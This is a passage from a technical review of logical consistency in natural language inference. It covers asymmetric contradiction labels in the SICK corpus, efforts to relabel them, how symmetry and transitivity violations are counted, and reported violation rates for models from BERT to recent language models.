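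The same paper also checked the 1,513 pairs labelled as entailment in one order and neutral in the other. It found 178 mistakes, only 2 of them due to unclear reference. Unclear reference should matter less for entailment than for contradiction. "A boy is on a climbing wall" entails "A boy is on a wall" whichever boy the reader has in mind, but it contradicts "A boy is on the ground" only if both sentences are about the same boy.

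Other asymmetric pairs contain a sentence that is ungrammatical or makes no sense. "A motorcycle is riding standing up on the seat of the vehicle" is presumably missing the word "rider", and "there is no person standing behind" lacks an object. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that each annotator mentally corrected such sentences in a different way. Other pairs are plain mistakes. In one, a blond girl dances behind the sound equipment in one sentence and in front of it in the other. The annotators labelled this pair a contradiction in one order and neutral in the other, perhaps because some of them imagined observers standing in different places.

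Eight pairs are labelled as entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other, seemingly because a word has more than one meaning. According to the labels, cracking an egg into a bowl entails cracking it into a dish, but cracking it into a dish contradicts cracking it into a bowl. A bowl is a kind of dish if "dish" means any container for food, but an alternative to a dish if "dish" means something flat. Each label is defensible under one of these meanings, but neither meaning supports both labels.

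The usual form of SICK hides this asymmetry because it has only one label per pair. The totals reported by Marelli and colleagues show how the asymmetric pairs were resolved. Their training and test sets together contain 1,424 contradictions, exactly the number of pairs that are contradictions in both orders. The 5,595 neutral pairs equal the 4,992 that are neutral in both orders plus all 603 that one group of annotators considered neutral and the other considered contradictory. The eight odd pairs count as entailments.

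### Repairing the labels

Kalouli and colleagues repaired the asymmetric pairs with their compromise, which assumes that simple, similar sentences describe a single event, whether they say "a" or "the". Under this assumption, "A man is getting off the car" and "A man is getting into a car" contradict each other in both orders. "There is no man singing and playing the guitar" mentions two actions, so they labeled it and "A man is playing a guitar" neutral in both orders. They also did not match "A man is eating a banana" with "The man is not eating a banana by a tree", because only the second sentence says where the man is.

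They call it a "linguistically bad" compromise to ignore the difference between "a" and "the", and some useful pairs are lost because they become neutral. They considered changing "a" to "the" throughout, but the result would no longer have been SICK. The repair also makes contradiction symmetric by rule, so we cannot use the repaired labels to learn whether people judge contradiction symmetrically without that rule.

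*MonaLog* (2019), which presents a logic-based entailment system, uses a hand-corrected part of SICK with 3,016 pairs, 409 of them with new labels. The paper re-examines about 400 pairs whose labels the earlier corrections had changed, and reports problems with roughly 100 of them.

Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) finally rechecked the whole corpus in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*. They ran four logic-based systems, one in two versions, and kept the original label wherever it agreed with at least three of the five outputs (or with all five, if the label was neutral). That left 3,138 pairs, which they labelled by hand over two years. They gave each of these pairs a label for strict logic and, where it differed, another for common sense. For example, "The woman is cutting a tomato" is strictly neutral towards "The woman is slicing a tomato", but most people would probably accept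 it as an entailment.

Under strict logic, 1,176 pairs changed, including 112 that the team marked as ungrammatical or absurd. The paper puts the changes at around 9% of the corpus, though the counts in its table add up to nearly 12%. By far the largest group, 699 pairs, went from neutral to contradiction, while only 34 went the other way. Many of the 699 are probably one-way contradictions that the standard version had changed to neutral, but the paper doesn't report the overlap.

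Kalouli and colleagues now suggest that annotators may have produced the asymmetric contradictions by mixing logic with common sense. Strictly speaking, a man who is painting is not drawing, but many people use the two words interchangeably. This may explain some cases, but reference still seems to be the main cause in their data. Almost as many neutral pairs became contradictions under strict logic (699) as under common sense (713), and both conditions used a new instruction to treat the sentences as being about the same people and events wherever possible.

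That instruction leaves much to convention. The team's first guidelines labelled the pair "A woman is walking" and "A woman is dancing" neutral, since she might do both at once. The final guidelines label it a contradiction, and do the same for "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking", on the grounds that both sentences describe the same walking event. Either choice satisfies symmetry if the annotators apply it in both orders.

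### Does clearer guidance solve the problem?

For *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students label 224 SICK pairs in both orders, with three students for each order. The students were instructed to assume that both sentences referred to the same person and event, but they still confused contradiction with neutral. One labelled a pair about a girl getting a tattoo and a girl having one removed as neutral because she "could be getting both at the same time". Others labelled an unrelated pair, about two fighting sumo wrestlers and a man on a water toy, as a contradiction.

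Agreement also depended on which sentence was the premise. All twelve students judged a small calibration set, and all agreed that a dog sprinting in the water entails a dog running in the water. When the two were swapped, a quarter chose entailment and the rest chose neutral. Across the 224 pairs, average agreement was 81% in the direction the researchers rated easier and 58% in the harder one. They rated the directions after seeing the students' answers, which may have inflated the gap.

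Individual annotators were also inconsistent in the calibration set. The same twelve students judged both orders of a pair describing a white dog standing on a grassy hill and a dog standing on the side of a mountain. Four called it a contradiction in one order and two did in the other, so at least two students broke symmetry. This is only one pair, and a vague one, but it suggests that using separate groups of annotators does not fully explain the asymmetry.

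Better instructions improve agreement between annotators, but less so on controversial pairs. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs to three groups of three students. On pairs the researchers considered clear-cut, agreement was 51% without guidelines, 72% with SNLI's and 77% with the improved guidelines from 2019. On controversial pairs it was 39%, 52% and 53%, so the extra guidance on reference made almost no difference there. For the Japanese version of SICK described in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022), annotators were told that both sentences describe the same situation, to avoid inconsistent contradictions. Agreement was still only moderate (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

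In 2017 Kalouli and colleagues proposed showing annotators the original picture as background for judging two sentences. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, tested something similar with 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral. The same five people judged each hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photo. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85, and the average barely changed. The result shows that people can look at the same scene and still disagree about whether a sentence is true of it. It doesn't refute the 2017 proposal, because here the photo replaced the premise instead of serving as background.

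Transitivity is harder to check in human labels because annotators rarely judge all three pairs in a chain, but there is reason to expect violations. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* finds that annotators tend to accept a hypothesis as entailed when it adds only a little to the premise, such as that the information came from a report. If each step in a chain adds a little, the last sentence may add too much for annotators to accept that the first entails it.

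### Violations inherited from the data

A model that reproduced SICK's labels perfectly in both orders would have 100% accuracy, but it would break the symmetry of contradiction in 17.7% of the cases where the rule applies. A model that always obeyed the rule would get at least one label wrong in each of the 611 asymmetric pairs, so its accuracy could not exceed 96.9%. A violation may therefore mean only that the model has learned the labels it was trained on.

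The 2022 re-annotation shows that models pick up such labelling habits. Kalouli and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later and stronger relative of BERT, on the original labels and tested them on new pairs. Where the strict-logic label matched the original one, RoBERTa scored 92%. Where the two differed, it scored 20% against the strict-logic label, and BERT did about the same. Random guessing would score 33%, so the models were probably following the old convention. Kalouli and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that these pairs are inherently difficult, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain scores below chance. Training on the strict-logic labels instead raised RoBERTa's score on these pairs to 57% and hardly changed its score on the others. BERT improved only to 29%. The experiment didn't test swapped pairs, so it doesn't show how many symmetry violations come from inherited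 labelling conventions.

A model may inherit the annotators' inconsistency indirectly. The standard version of SICK gives no pair two conflicting labels, but it labels some pairs about "a boy" and "a boy" as contradictions and very similar pairs as neutral. A model trained on it may then give the two labels nearly equal probability, so a change as small as swapping the sentences can change its answer. Nobody collected labels for SNLI in both orders, so there is no human rate of inconsistency to compare a model with.

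Contradiction between ordinary captions is symmetric under any fixed convention about reference, so faulty labels don't excuse asymmetric predictions. Kalouli and colleagues therefore argue that a system meant to reason logically needs symmetric contradictions, and that developers should repair the labels before they train or test on them. When a model's predictions are asymmetric, one of the two answers is wrong whatever the source of the error, and a user who relies on it will be misled. The source does matter for the remedy, because if the training labels are asymmetric, a different network or more training on the same data may only reproduce the asymmetry more faithfully.

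## How violations are detected and counted

A consistency test has the same steps whatever the rule:

1. Choose a rule that is valid under the definitions of the labels.
2. Form groups of sentences. Reflexivity needs one sentence, which serves as both premise and hypothesis. Symmetry needs two sentences and the transitivity rules need three. The sentences can come from anywhere, since the test uses no gold labels.
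3. Ask the model about each ordered pair separately. A symmetry test needs its labels for (a,b) and (b,a), and a transitivity test needs them for (a,b), (b,c) and (a,c).
4. Check the labels against the rule. If the "if" part doesn't hold, the rule doesn't apply to the group. If it holds and the "then" part doesn't, the group is a violation.
5. Report the violations as a share, and state what they are a share of.

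Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester can check that the program returns the same value for x and −x without knowing the square of x.

The third step assumes that the model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. A trained classifier does, but a language model may not, so it can break a rule by chance. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 groups on which language models had failed a metamorphic test and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, though 62% failed on more than half. With language models, it is worth repeating the questions before counting violations.

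### Two violation rates

Li and colleagues define two rates. Let T be the number of groups tested, A the number of groups in which the "if" part of at least one rule holds, and V the number of groups that break at least one rule. Then

global violation rate = V / T

conditional violation rate = V / A

Ordinary error is a special case of both rates. One can write a gold label as a rule with no condition, such as "in every case, the label of (a,b) is contradiction". The "if" part of such a rule always holds, so A equals T and the two rates are the same. A pair breaks the rule exactly when the model's label differs from the gold label, so V is the number of mistakes. If a model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 test pairs and the gold labels are the only rules, both rates are 10%.

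For other rules, the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a model labels 100 of 100,000 pairs as contradictions, but none of the swapped pairs. Its global rate for symmetry is only 0.1%, but its conditional rate is 100%. The global rate is low only because the model rarely predicts "contradiction". The conditional rate, however, doesn't show how often a user would encounter the problem, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting both.

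The gap between the global and conditional rates is especially wide for transitivity, because a rule applies only when the model predicts two particular labels. In one of their BERT models, the rule for entailment followed by contradiction had a global violation rate of 1.8% and a conditional rate of 49.6%. Dividing the first by the second shows that the rule applied to only about 3.6% of the groups. The conditional rate for all four transitivity rules together was lower, about 15%, because most of the groups to which any rule applied began with a neutral pair, and the model broke the two rules for such groups only 9% of the time.

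### One set of answers, several percentages

Li and colleagues tested symmetry on 100,000 pairs of captions from MS COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. They drew the captions at random from the same topic and asked BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI, about each pair in both orders. One training run gave these counts:

| Label of (a,b) | (b,a) entailment | (b,a) contradiction | (b,a) neutral |
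|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| Contradiction | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
| Neutral | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

The model labelled 10,712 pairs as contradictions in both orders. It labelled another 16,091 pairs (1,491 + 1,508 + 6,459 + 6,633) as contradictions in only one order, and each of these breaks symmetry. There are at least four reasonable ways to turn these counts into a percentage.

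| What is counted | Violations | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (global rate) | 16,091 | 100,000 | 16.1% |
| Pairs with a contradiction in at least one order (conditional rate) | 16,091 | 26,803 | 60.0% |
| Contradiction labels in the first order | 7,967 | 18,679 | 42.7% |
| Contradiction labels in either order | 16,091 | 37,515 | 42.9% |

The 60% and the 43% differ because a pair that the model labels as a contradiction in both orders is one pair but two labels. If r is the rate per pair and q the rate per label over both orders, then

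q = r / (2 − r)

The two figures for SICK's annotators, 30% of pairs and 17.7% of labels, are related in the same way.

Li and colleagues' 60% is the share of asymmetric pairs among those with at least one contradiction. They explain it differently, saying that if BERT labels one order a contradiction, the chance of an inconsistent answer on the other order is about 60%. That chance is the rate per label, which is 43%.

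Minervini and Riedel use the rate per label and test only the original order of the pairs in SNLI's training set. For the decomposable attention model (DAM), an older network, they report a symmetry violation rate of 16.7%. Of the 171,728 pairs that the model labelled as contradictions, 28,680 lost that label after the swap. This rate looks much lower than BERT's 60%.

Their other counts allow the rate to be calculated by Li and colleagues' method. Pairs that became contradictions after the swap violate the two exclusion rules, under which an entailment or neutral label rules out a contradiction in the reverse order. There were 11,599 such pairs among the entailments and 29,635 among the neutral pairs. Adding the 28,680 gives 69,914 asymmetric pairs, out of 212,962 with a contradiction in at least one order, so the conditional rate is 32.8%. The fair comparison is therefore 33% with 60%,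 or 17% with 43%. The sentences still differ, because DAM labelled pairs it had been trained on and BERT labelled random combinations of captions.

Other papers use different denominators. *BeliefBank* (2021), which checks whether a language model's true-or-false beliefs are consistent, adopts the conditional rate of Li and colleagues under the same name but counts rules instead of groups. Each swapped pair involves two rules, one for each direction, and both apply when the model finds a contradiction in both orders. Counted this way, BERT's rate would be 42.9%. *Math Natural Language Inference* starts from pairs whose gold label is contradiction and reports 49 asymmetric answers out of 495, although it explains the 495 as five times 93, which is 465. When the denominator is based on gold labels, a model that wrongly labels a pair neutral in both orders lowers its violation rate.

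Counting violations over larger units also gives a higher percentage, even when no particular document is unusually inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents in pairs, and looked for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33 to 50% of the documents had at least one. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low rate per group hides serious inconsistency in some documents. This is true of the worst judge, for which 30% of the groups for one document were cycles. But eight summaries make 56 groups of three, so a rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in about 36% of the documents even if cycles were scattered at random. The most consistent judge had cycles in 33% of the documents,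 so its cycles need not be concentrated in a few of them.

A reader comparing two papers needs the raw counts, or at least the number of groups tested and the number to which the rule applied. The global rate alone is not enough, even when both papers test the same model and rule. For example, adding 100,000 pairs that BERT labels neutral in both orders would halve its global rate but leave its conditional rate at 60%.

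### Measuring how badly a rule is broken

All these rates treat a narrow failure and a flagrant one alike. Minervini and Riedel therefore also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its labels. Their measure of inconsistency is

max(0, p(if) − p(then))

where p(if) and p(then) are the probabilities of the two parts of the rule. If the "if" part has two conditions, p(if) is the smaller of their probabilities. The measure is zero when the "then" part is at least as probable as the "if" part, and it approaches one when the model is sure of the "if" part and rejects the "then" part.

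In one of their examples, the premise is "A dog is swimming outside" and the hypothesis is "A dog swims in the water". DAM labels this a contradiction with probability 0.99. For the swapped pair it prefers another label, and the probability of contradiction is close to zero. The inconsistency is therefore

max(0, 0.99 − 0.00) = 0.99

A transitivity example has three sentences:

- a: "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman."
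- b: "A male is getting a drink of water."
- c: "A man is getting a drink of water."

DAM gives E(a,b) a probability of 0.96 and E(b,c) a probability of 0.93, and p(if) is the smaller of the two, 0.93. This is the highest value their joint probability could have, because two statements can't be more probable together than the less probable one is alone. Multiplying the two would give 0.89. For (a,c), DAM gives a label other than entailment a probability of 0.97, which leaves at most 0.03 for entailment. The inconsistency is therefore between 0.93 − 0.03 = 0.90 and 0.93, though the paper prints 0.94, slightly more than its formula allows.

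The graded measure and the count can disagree. If contradiction is the most probable label in both orders, with a probability of 0.99 in one and 0.50 in the other, the model obeys symmetry but the measure is 0.49. The labels can also break the rule "if C(a,b), then C(b,a)" while the measure for that rule is zero. This happens if contradiction is the most probable label for (a,b) at 0.40, but has 0.45 for (b,a), where neutral has 0.50. The graded measure is most useful for ranking sentences by how badly a model handles them, and developers can also train a model to reduce it.

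### Allowing for luck

Rules also differ in how easily a model can satisfy them by chance. If a model picks each label at random, with equal probability, its labels for a swapped pair can combine in nine equally likely ways. Four of these break symmetry, so its global violation rate is 44%. For transitivity proper, the same model's rate is only 7%, because the rule excludes just two of the 27 possible combinations of labels for three sentences.

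Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose a correction for this. They test which words a language model accepts as continuations of a sentence, not entailment labels, but the same calculation works for both. They first measure how informative a rule is:

informativeness = −log₂(share of possible combinations that satisfy the rule)

This gives 0.85 bits for symmetry and 0.11 bits for transitivity proper when there are three labels. They then rescale the model's result. If s is the degree to which the model satisfies the rule and s₀ the degree expected by chance, the corrected score is

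(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

A score of 1 means the model always satisfies the rule, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance.

Because BERT labelled about 60% of the caption pairs as neutral, a baseline that keeps its label frequencies but assigns the labels to pairs at random is more suitable than a uniform guesser. This baseline would break symmetry in 30.5% of the pairs and at least one transitivity rule in 11.4% of the groups of three. BERT's rates were 16.1% and 4.7%, which gives corrected scores of 0.47 for symmetry and 0.59 for transitivity.

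The model's raw global violation rate is more than three times as high for symmetry as for transitivity, but most of that difference comes from the rules themselves. The correction also makes some low rates less reassuring. BERT broke the rule "if N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c)" in only 9% of the groups to which it applied, but random assignment would have broken it in only 19%.

A test of a weak enough rule finds almost no violations. For example, Cho and colleagues used SNLI to test a weaker form of transitivity, in which E(a,b) and E(b,c) imply only that a does not contradict c. The violation rate across 3,013 groups rounded to 0%, even though the models had mislabelled the original pair in 27% of them.

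### What a violation proves

When a model breaks a valid rule, at least one of its labels is wrong, even if nobody knows the right ones. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the same argument to find mistakes in chess programs that play better than any human. If a program's estimate of who is winning changes when the board is mirrored in a way that cannot affect the game, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

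Counting violations gives a lower bound on the number of errors. If no two violations share a label, each contains a separate error, so the model has made at least as many errors as there are violations. BERT gave 200,000 labels to the swapped caption pairs and broke symmetry in 16,091 of the pairs. If symmetry holds for these pairs, at least 8% of the labels are wrong. Symmetry should hold for ordinary captions as long as the same convention about reference applies in both orders.

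Violations can be counted as separate errors only if they share no labels. If a model wrongly labels (a,b) as entailment, that one error can violate transitivity with a hundred different sentences c. The lower bound on wrong labels is also weaker for groups of three, because each group has three labels. Even if no groups overlap, BERT's global rate of 4.7% for the transitivity rules shows only that at least about 1.6% of the labels are wrong.

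The true error rate can be much higher than either bound. A pair that breaks symmetry may contain two wrong labels. For example, if the model predicts E(a,b) and C(b,a), the correct label could be neutral in both cases. Errors that don't break any rule aren't counted.

A violation doesn't show which label is wrong. In the example of the boy at the fountain, DAM was right that a entails b, because a boy is a male. It was wrong that b entails c, because a male need not be a man. It correctly did not label a as entailing c, and this was the most confident of its three answers. Changing that label to entailment would have made the labels consistent but added a second error.

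Finding the faulty label requires further evidence or assumptions. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) treats the accuracy of each classifier as unknown and estimates it from the whole pattern of conflicts. If one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong, and the method works out which error is more probable given all the other labels the two have assigned. Unlike the lower bound, which depends only on the rule, the resulting estimate depends on a statistical model.

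A violation is only certain to be an error if the rule is valid for the sentences tested. Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors as a result. Many of the tests run by Cho and colleagues are less strict. These tests automatically rewrite a sentence, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, and count a violation if the model's answer changes. When Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand across four language tasks, only 62% were real faults. False alarms arose most often because the rewriting had changed the meaning too much or too little. A symmetry test avoids this problem because it swaps the sentences without changing their wording.

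### What the tests miss

Suppose a model ignores its input and always returns the same label. The table shows how three such models do on the eight rules. "Never applies" means that the rule's "if" part never holds, so the model cannot break the rule.

| Rule | Always entailment | Always neutral | Always contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(a,a) | obeys | **breaks** | **breaks** |
| If C(a,b), then C(b,a) | never applies | never applies | obeys |
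| If E(a,b), then not C(b,a) | obeys | never applies | never applies |
| If N(a,b), then not C(b,a) | never applies | obeys | never applies |
| If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c) | obeys | never applies | never applies |
| If E(a,b) and C(b,c), then C(a,c) | never applies | never applies | never applies |
| If N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c) | never applies | never applies | never applies |
| If N(a,b) and C(b,c), then not E(a,c) | never applies | never applies | never applies |

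A model that always answers "entailment" passes every rule, and models that always answer "neutral" or "contradiction" fail only reflexivity. Most of these passes are vacuous, meaning that the rule is satisfied only because it never applies. The global violation rate for a vacuous pass is 0%. The conditional rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined and therefore a more useful warning, provided that the tester doesn't enter it as zero. Reporting how many groups each rule applied to reveals the problem in all three models, because for each of them at least five of the eight rules never apply.

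A model that reads "asleep" as "awake" wherever the word occurs, but otherwise labels every pair correctly, would also pass, and not vacuously. Given the premise "The man is running" and the hypothesis "The man is asleep", it answers "entailment", because a running man is awake. In the other order it answers "neutral", because a man who is awake may or may not be running. Both answers are wrong, since the sentences contradict each other. Yet the model will never break any of the eight rules on ordinary sentences, because the rules constrain only how labels fit together, and its labels are exactly right for a language in which "asleep" means "awake".

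Real models can also pass these tests with wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two other language models on SNLI pairs, the models gave the original pair a wrong label but still passed in 23% of the groups, and gave it a wrong label and failed in another 6%. The tests therefore caught only about a fifth of the wrong labels on the original pairs. One likely reason is that a model that misunderstands a sentence tends to misunderstand a slightly altered version in the same way.

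Accuracy can also miss inconsistencies. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several language models on 350 logic questions and on reformulations of each, such as a double negative or the contrapositive. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its answers were consistent across all versions for only 60.3% of them. It therefore got about four original questions wrong but was inconsistent on 139. For at least 135 of those 139, its original answer was right, so the mistake must be in a reformulation, which the accuracy figure does not cover.

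## Violation counts on unlabelled and recombined sentences

The first large violation counts date from 2018 and 2019 and come from networks that are now obsolete. The counts are still useful because each study ran several models on the same sentences, so differences between the models can't come from the choice of test.

Minervini and Riedel tested three networks on the sentences of SNLI's training set, which all three had been trained on. The oldest, cBiLSTM, reads the premise and then the hypothesis word by word and has to keep the premise in memory. DAM matches each word with similar words in the other sentence. ESIM does this matching and also reads the words in order. The table shows their test accuracy and how often each broke the four rules that involve only one or two sentences.

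| | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the SNLI test set | 81.0% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Breaks E(a,a) | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| Breaks "if C(a,b), then C(b,a)" | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| Breaks "if E(a,b), then not C(b,a)" | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| Breaks "if N(a,b), then not C(b,a)" | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |
| Asymmetric share of pairs with a contradiction in at least one order | 59.5% | 32.8% | 20.4% |

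The last row follows from the published counts and is the conditional rate per pair.

DAM and ESIM differ by only one point of accuracy, but DAM does better on reflexivity and ESIM does better on symmetry. Out of 1.1 million cases, ESIM failed 10,985 times to predict that a sentence entails itself, and DAM only 956 times. When the two sentences of a predicted contradiction were swapped, DAM stopped predicting contradiction 1.7 times as often as ESIM. So it makes little sense to call either model "more consistent" without naming the rule. DAM's near-perfect reflexivity probably comes from its design, since every word has an exact match when the two sentences are identical, so it is weak evidence of whether the model understands the sentence.

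The cBiLSTM result is more worrying. The model labelled 81% of the test pairs correctly, but nearly a quarter of the time it failed to predict that a sentence entails itself, a fault that a test set of ordinary pairs does not reveal.

When a network's labels for a training pair (a,b) and its swapped version (b,a) conflict, the label for (b,a) is more likely to be wrong, because the network had learned the annotators' label for (a,b) but had seen none for (b,a). Minervini and Riedel found that the worst violations often involved two sentences of different length. The model tended to predict entailment between a longer sentence and a shorter one, which is a sensible guess if the longer sentence is the premise but a poor one if it is the hypothesis.

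### Random captions

Li and colleagues counted violations on random MS COCO captions. They trained BERT on different amounts of SNLI and MultiNLI, three times for each amount, and averaged the results. These violation rates are conditional.

| Share of the training data | SNLI accuracy | Symmetry broken | Transitivity rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 71.7% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 14.8% |
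| 20% | 87.8% | 64.3% | 14.4% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 59.6% | 14.8% |

With a hundred times as much training data, the model made about half as many mistakes on SNLI. Symmetry improved much less, and transitivity didn't improve at all. The choice of training dataset also made little difference, with BERT breaking symmetry in 60.3% of cases after training on SNLI alone and in 58.9% after training on MultiNLI alone.

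BERT's earlier training on large amounts of text reduced violations only when labelled data was scarce. Li and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network without that training. With all the labelled data, the LSTM broke symmetry in 53.6% of cases and the transitivity rules in 16.0%, about the same as BERT. With only 5% of the data, it did worse than BERT on both.

The transitivity violation rate of about 15% is an average over four rules, and the rate for one of them, entailment followed by contradiction, is 49.6%. The next table gives the rate for each rule for one of the BERT models, along with the rates for random labels with the same frequencies as BERT's.

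| Rule | Groups it applies to | Broken by BERT | Broken by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c) | 4.4% | 16.0% | 79% |
| If E(a,b) and C(b,c), then C(a,c) | 3.6% | 49.6% | 81% |
| If N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c) | 13% | 9.0% | 19% |
| If N(a,b) and C(b,c), then not E(a,c) | 11% | 9.3% | 21% |

The second rule applies to only about a ninth of the groups covered by any of the four rules, but it accounts for 38% of all violations. BERT also did worst on this rule relative to chance, breaking it about three fifths as often as random labels would, compared with a fifth as often for transitivity proper and about half as often for the other two.

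BERT was not necessarily wrong about (a,c) in half of these groups. Random captions on the same topic should mostly be neutral, as Li and colleagues expected, so many of the contradictions BERT predicts between them must be false alarms. If C(b,c) is a false alarm, neutral may well be the right label for (a,c).

### Contradictions that annotators had confirmed

BECEL, the 2022 benchmark by Jang and colleagues, starts from gold labels instead. For each task, they fine-tuned a language model on the training data and compared its answers to the original test items with its answers to altered versions. The benchmark includes 19 such comparisons across seven datasets, covering swapping, chaining, paraphrase, negation and the joining of two texts that have the same label. They tested 14 models, a base and a large version from each of seven families, and averaged five runs of each.

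The symmetry test on SNLI reversed the sentence order in the 3,237 test pairs with the gold label contradiction and counted how often the model's label changed. The transitivity test used the 2,375 shared-premise items that had passed the human filter, and counted an item only if the model had labelled both original pairs correctly.

| Family | Symmetry, base | Symmetry, large | Transitivity, base | Transitivity, large |
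|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.1% | 10.2% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| RoBERTa | 9.3% | 9.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| ELECTRA | 9.5% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 9.5% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 | 23.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
| BART | 14.4% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| T5 | 10.6% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more consistent. Across the benchmark, many of the differences between base and large versions were not statistically significant, and some favoured the base version. On SNLI, however, the large version did better on both rules in six of the seven families, and the average rate of symmetry violations fell from 12.6% to 8.8%. The conclusion better fits their results on RTE, where the large versions of ERNIE 2.0 and BART changed their answers after a swap far more often than the base versions (22.8% against 13.2%, and 27.2% against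 18.3%). All fourteen models are tiny by current standards, so the comparison can't show what happens at today's sizes.

The low violation rates for transitivity may overstate the models' consistency. In BECEL's rules, too, the original contradiction and the new pair have the same hypothesis, c, so a model that judges by the hypothesis alone passes every transitivity item but often fails when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. This may partly explain why every model in the table has a lower violation rate for transitivity than for symmetry.

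Jang and colleagues suspect this kind of shortcut in another of their tests. They negated the hypothesis of entailed pairs and checked whether the models changed the label. The models failed to do so in 5 to 30% of cases on SNLI, but in 16 to 77% on RTE. In SNLI's training data, 68% of the hypotheses with a negation belong to contradictions. A model that has learned this annotation artefact can get the altered pair right just by noticing the word "not", so the artefact can lower its violation rate as well as raise its accuracy.

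They also retrained ELECTRA on only 6,000 SNLI pairs. The large version's accuracy dropped from 93.5 to 85.6%, while its rate of transitivity violations rose only from 2.5 to 3.3%. The base version's accuracy fell to 64.8%, and its violation rate tripled to 10.0%. The test leaves out every item whose original pairs the model got wrong, so accuracy can drop without the violation rate rising.

Later work has reused the swapped pairs more than the chained ones. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024), for instance, focuses on swaps, paraphrases and negations.

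### Chains with generated sentences

In January 2026 Blanck and colleagues built the chains of linked sentence pairs that SNLI lacks. They gave SNLI hypotheses to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, and asked it to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence for each. The model's instructions were like those given to SNLI's writers. If a is a photo caption, b its SNLI hypothesis and c a sentence generated from b, the labels of (a,b) and (b,c) are known, and we can use the rules to work out what they imply for (a,c).

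The model under test, RoBERTa+SE, is a version of RoBERTa that weighs stretches of text against one another and bases its answer on them. Blanck and colleagues trained it on a mix of SNLI and generated pairs, and it reached an F1 score of 90.7% on the SNLI test set. The main results cover only groups whose starting pairs the model had labelled correctly, which left between 2,400 and 3,100 groups for each rule. An appendix gives the results for all groups. The table shows how often the model's last label agreed with the rule.

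| Rule | Correct starting labels only | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| If C(a,b), then C(b,a) | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| If E(a,b), then not C(b,a) | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| If N(a,b), then not C(b,a) | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| If E(a,b) and E(b,c), then E(a,c) | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| If E(a,b) and C(b,c), then C(a,c) | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| If N(a,b) and E(b,c), then not C(a,c) | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| If N(a,b) and C(b,c), then not E(a,c) | 99.7% | 99.3% |
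| If E(a,b) and N(a,c), then N(b,c) | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| If N(a,b) and C(a,c), then not E(b,c) | 99.2% | 98.5% |

In the last two rows, c is a second SNLI hypothesis for the same caption.

RoBERTa+SE violated symmetry of contradiction notably often. When it had correctly labelled a pair as a contradiction, it labelled the swapped pair neutral 20.1% of the time and an entailment 0.4% of the time. The rule for entailment followed by contradiction, which BERT broke in half of the random groups, held in 98.3% of cases here.

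The right-hand column uses the dataset's starting labels even where the model disagreed with them, so it counts ordinary mistakes as well as strict inconsistencies. Without the filter, failures to chain two entailments rise from 3.2% to 7.0%.

The high scores for chains may be partly due to the wording of c. Blanck and colleagues noticed that the model tends to give a hypothesis the same label when it is paired with a different premise. In all four transitivity rules, c is the hypothesis of both (b,c) and (a,c). The labels of the generated sentences can also often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A version of the model given only the hypotheses scored about 77% on the generated sentences, compared with about 70% on SNLI's own.

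Reversing the order of the sentences removes this help. In the groups where a entails b and b contradicts c, the model labelled (a,c) as a contradiction 98.3% of the time, but (c,a) only 74.3% of the time. It therefore labelled at least 24% of these pairs as contradictions in one order and as something else in the other.

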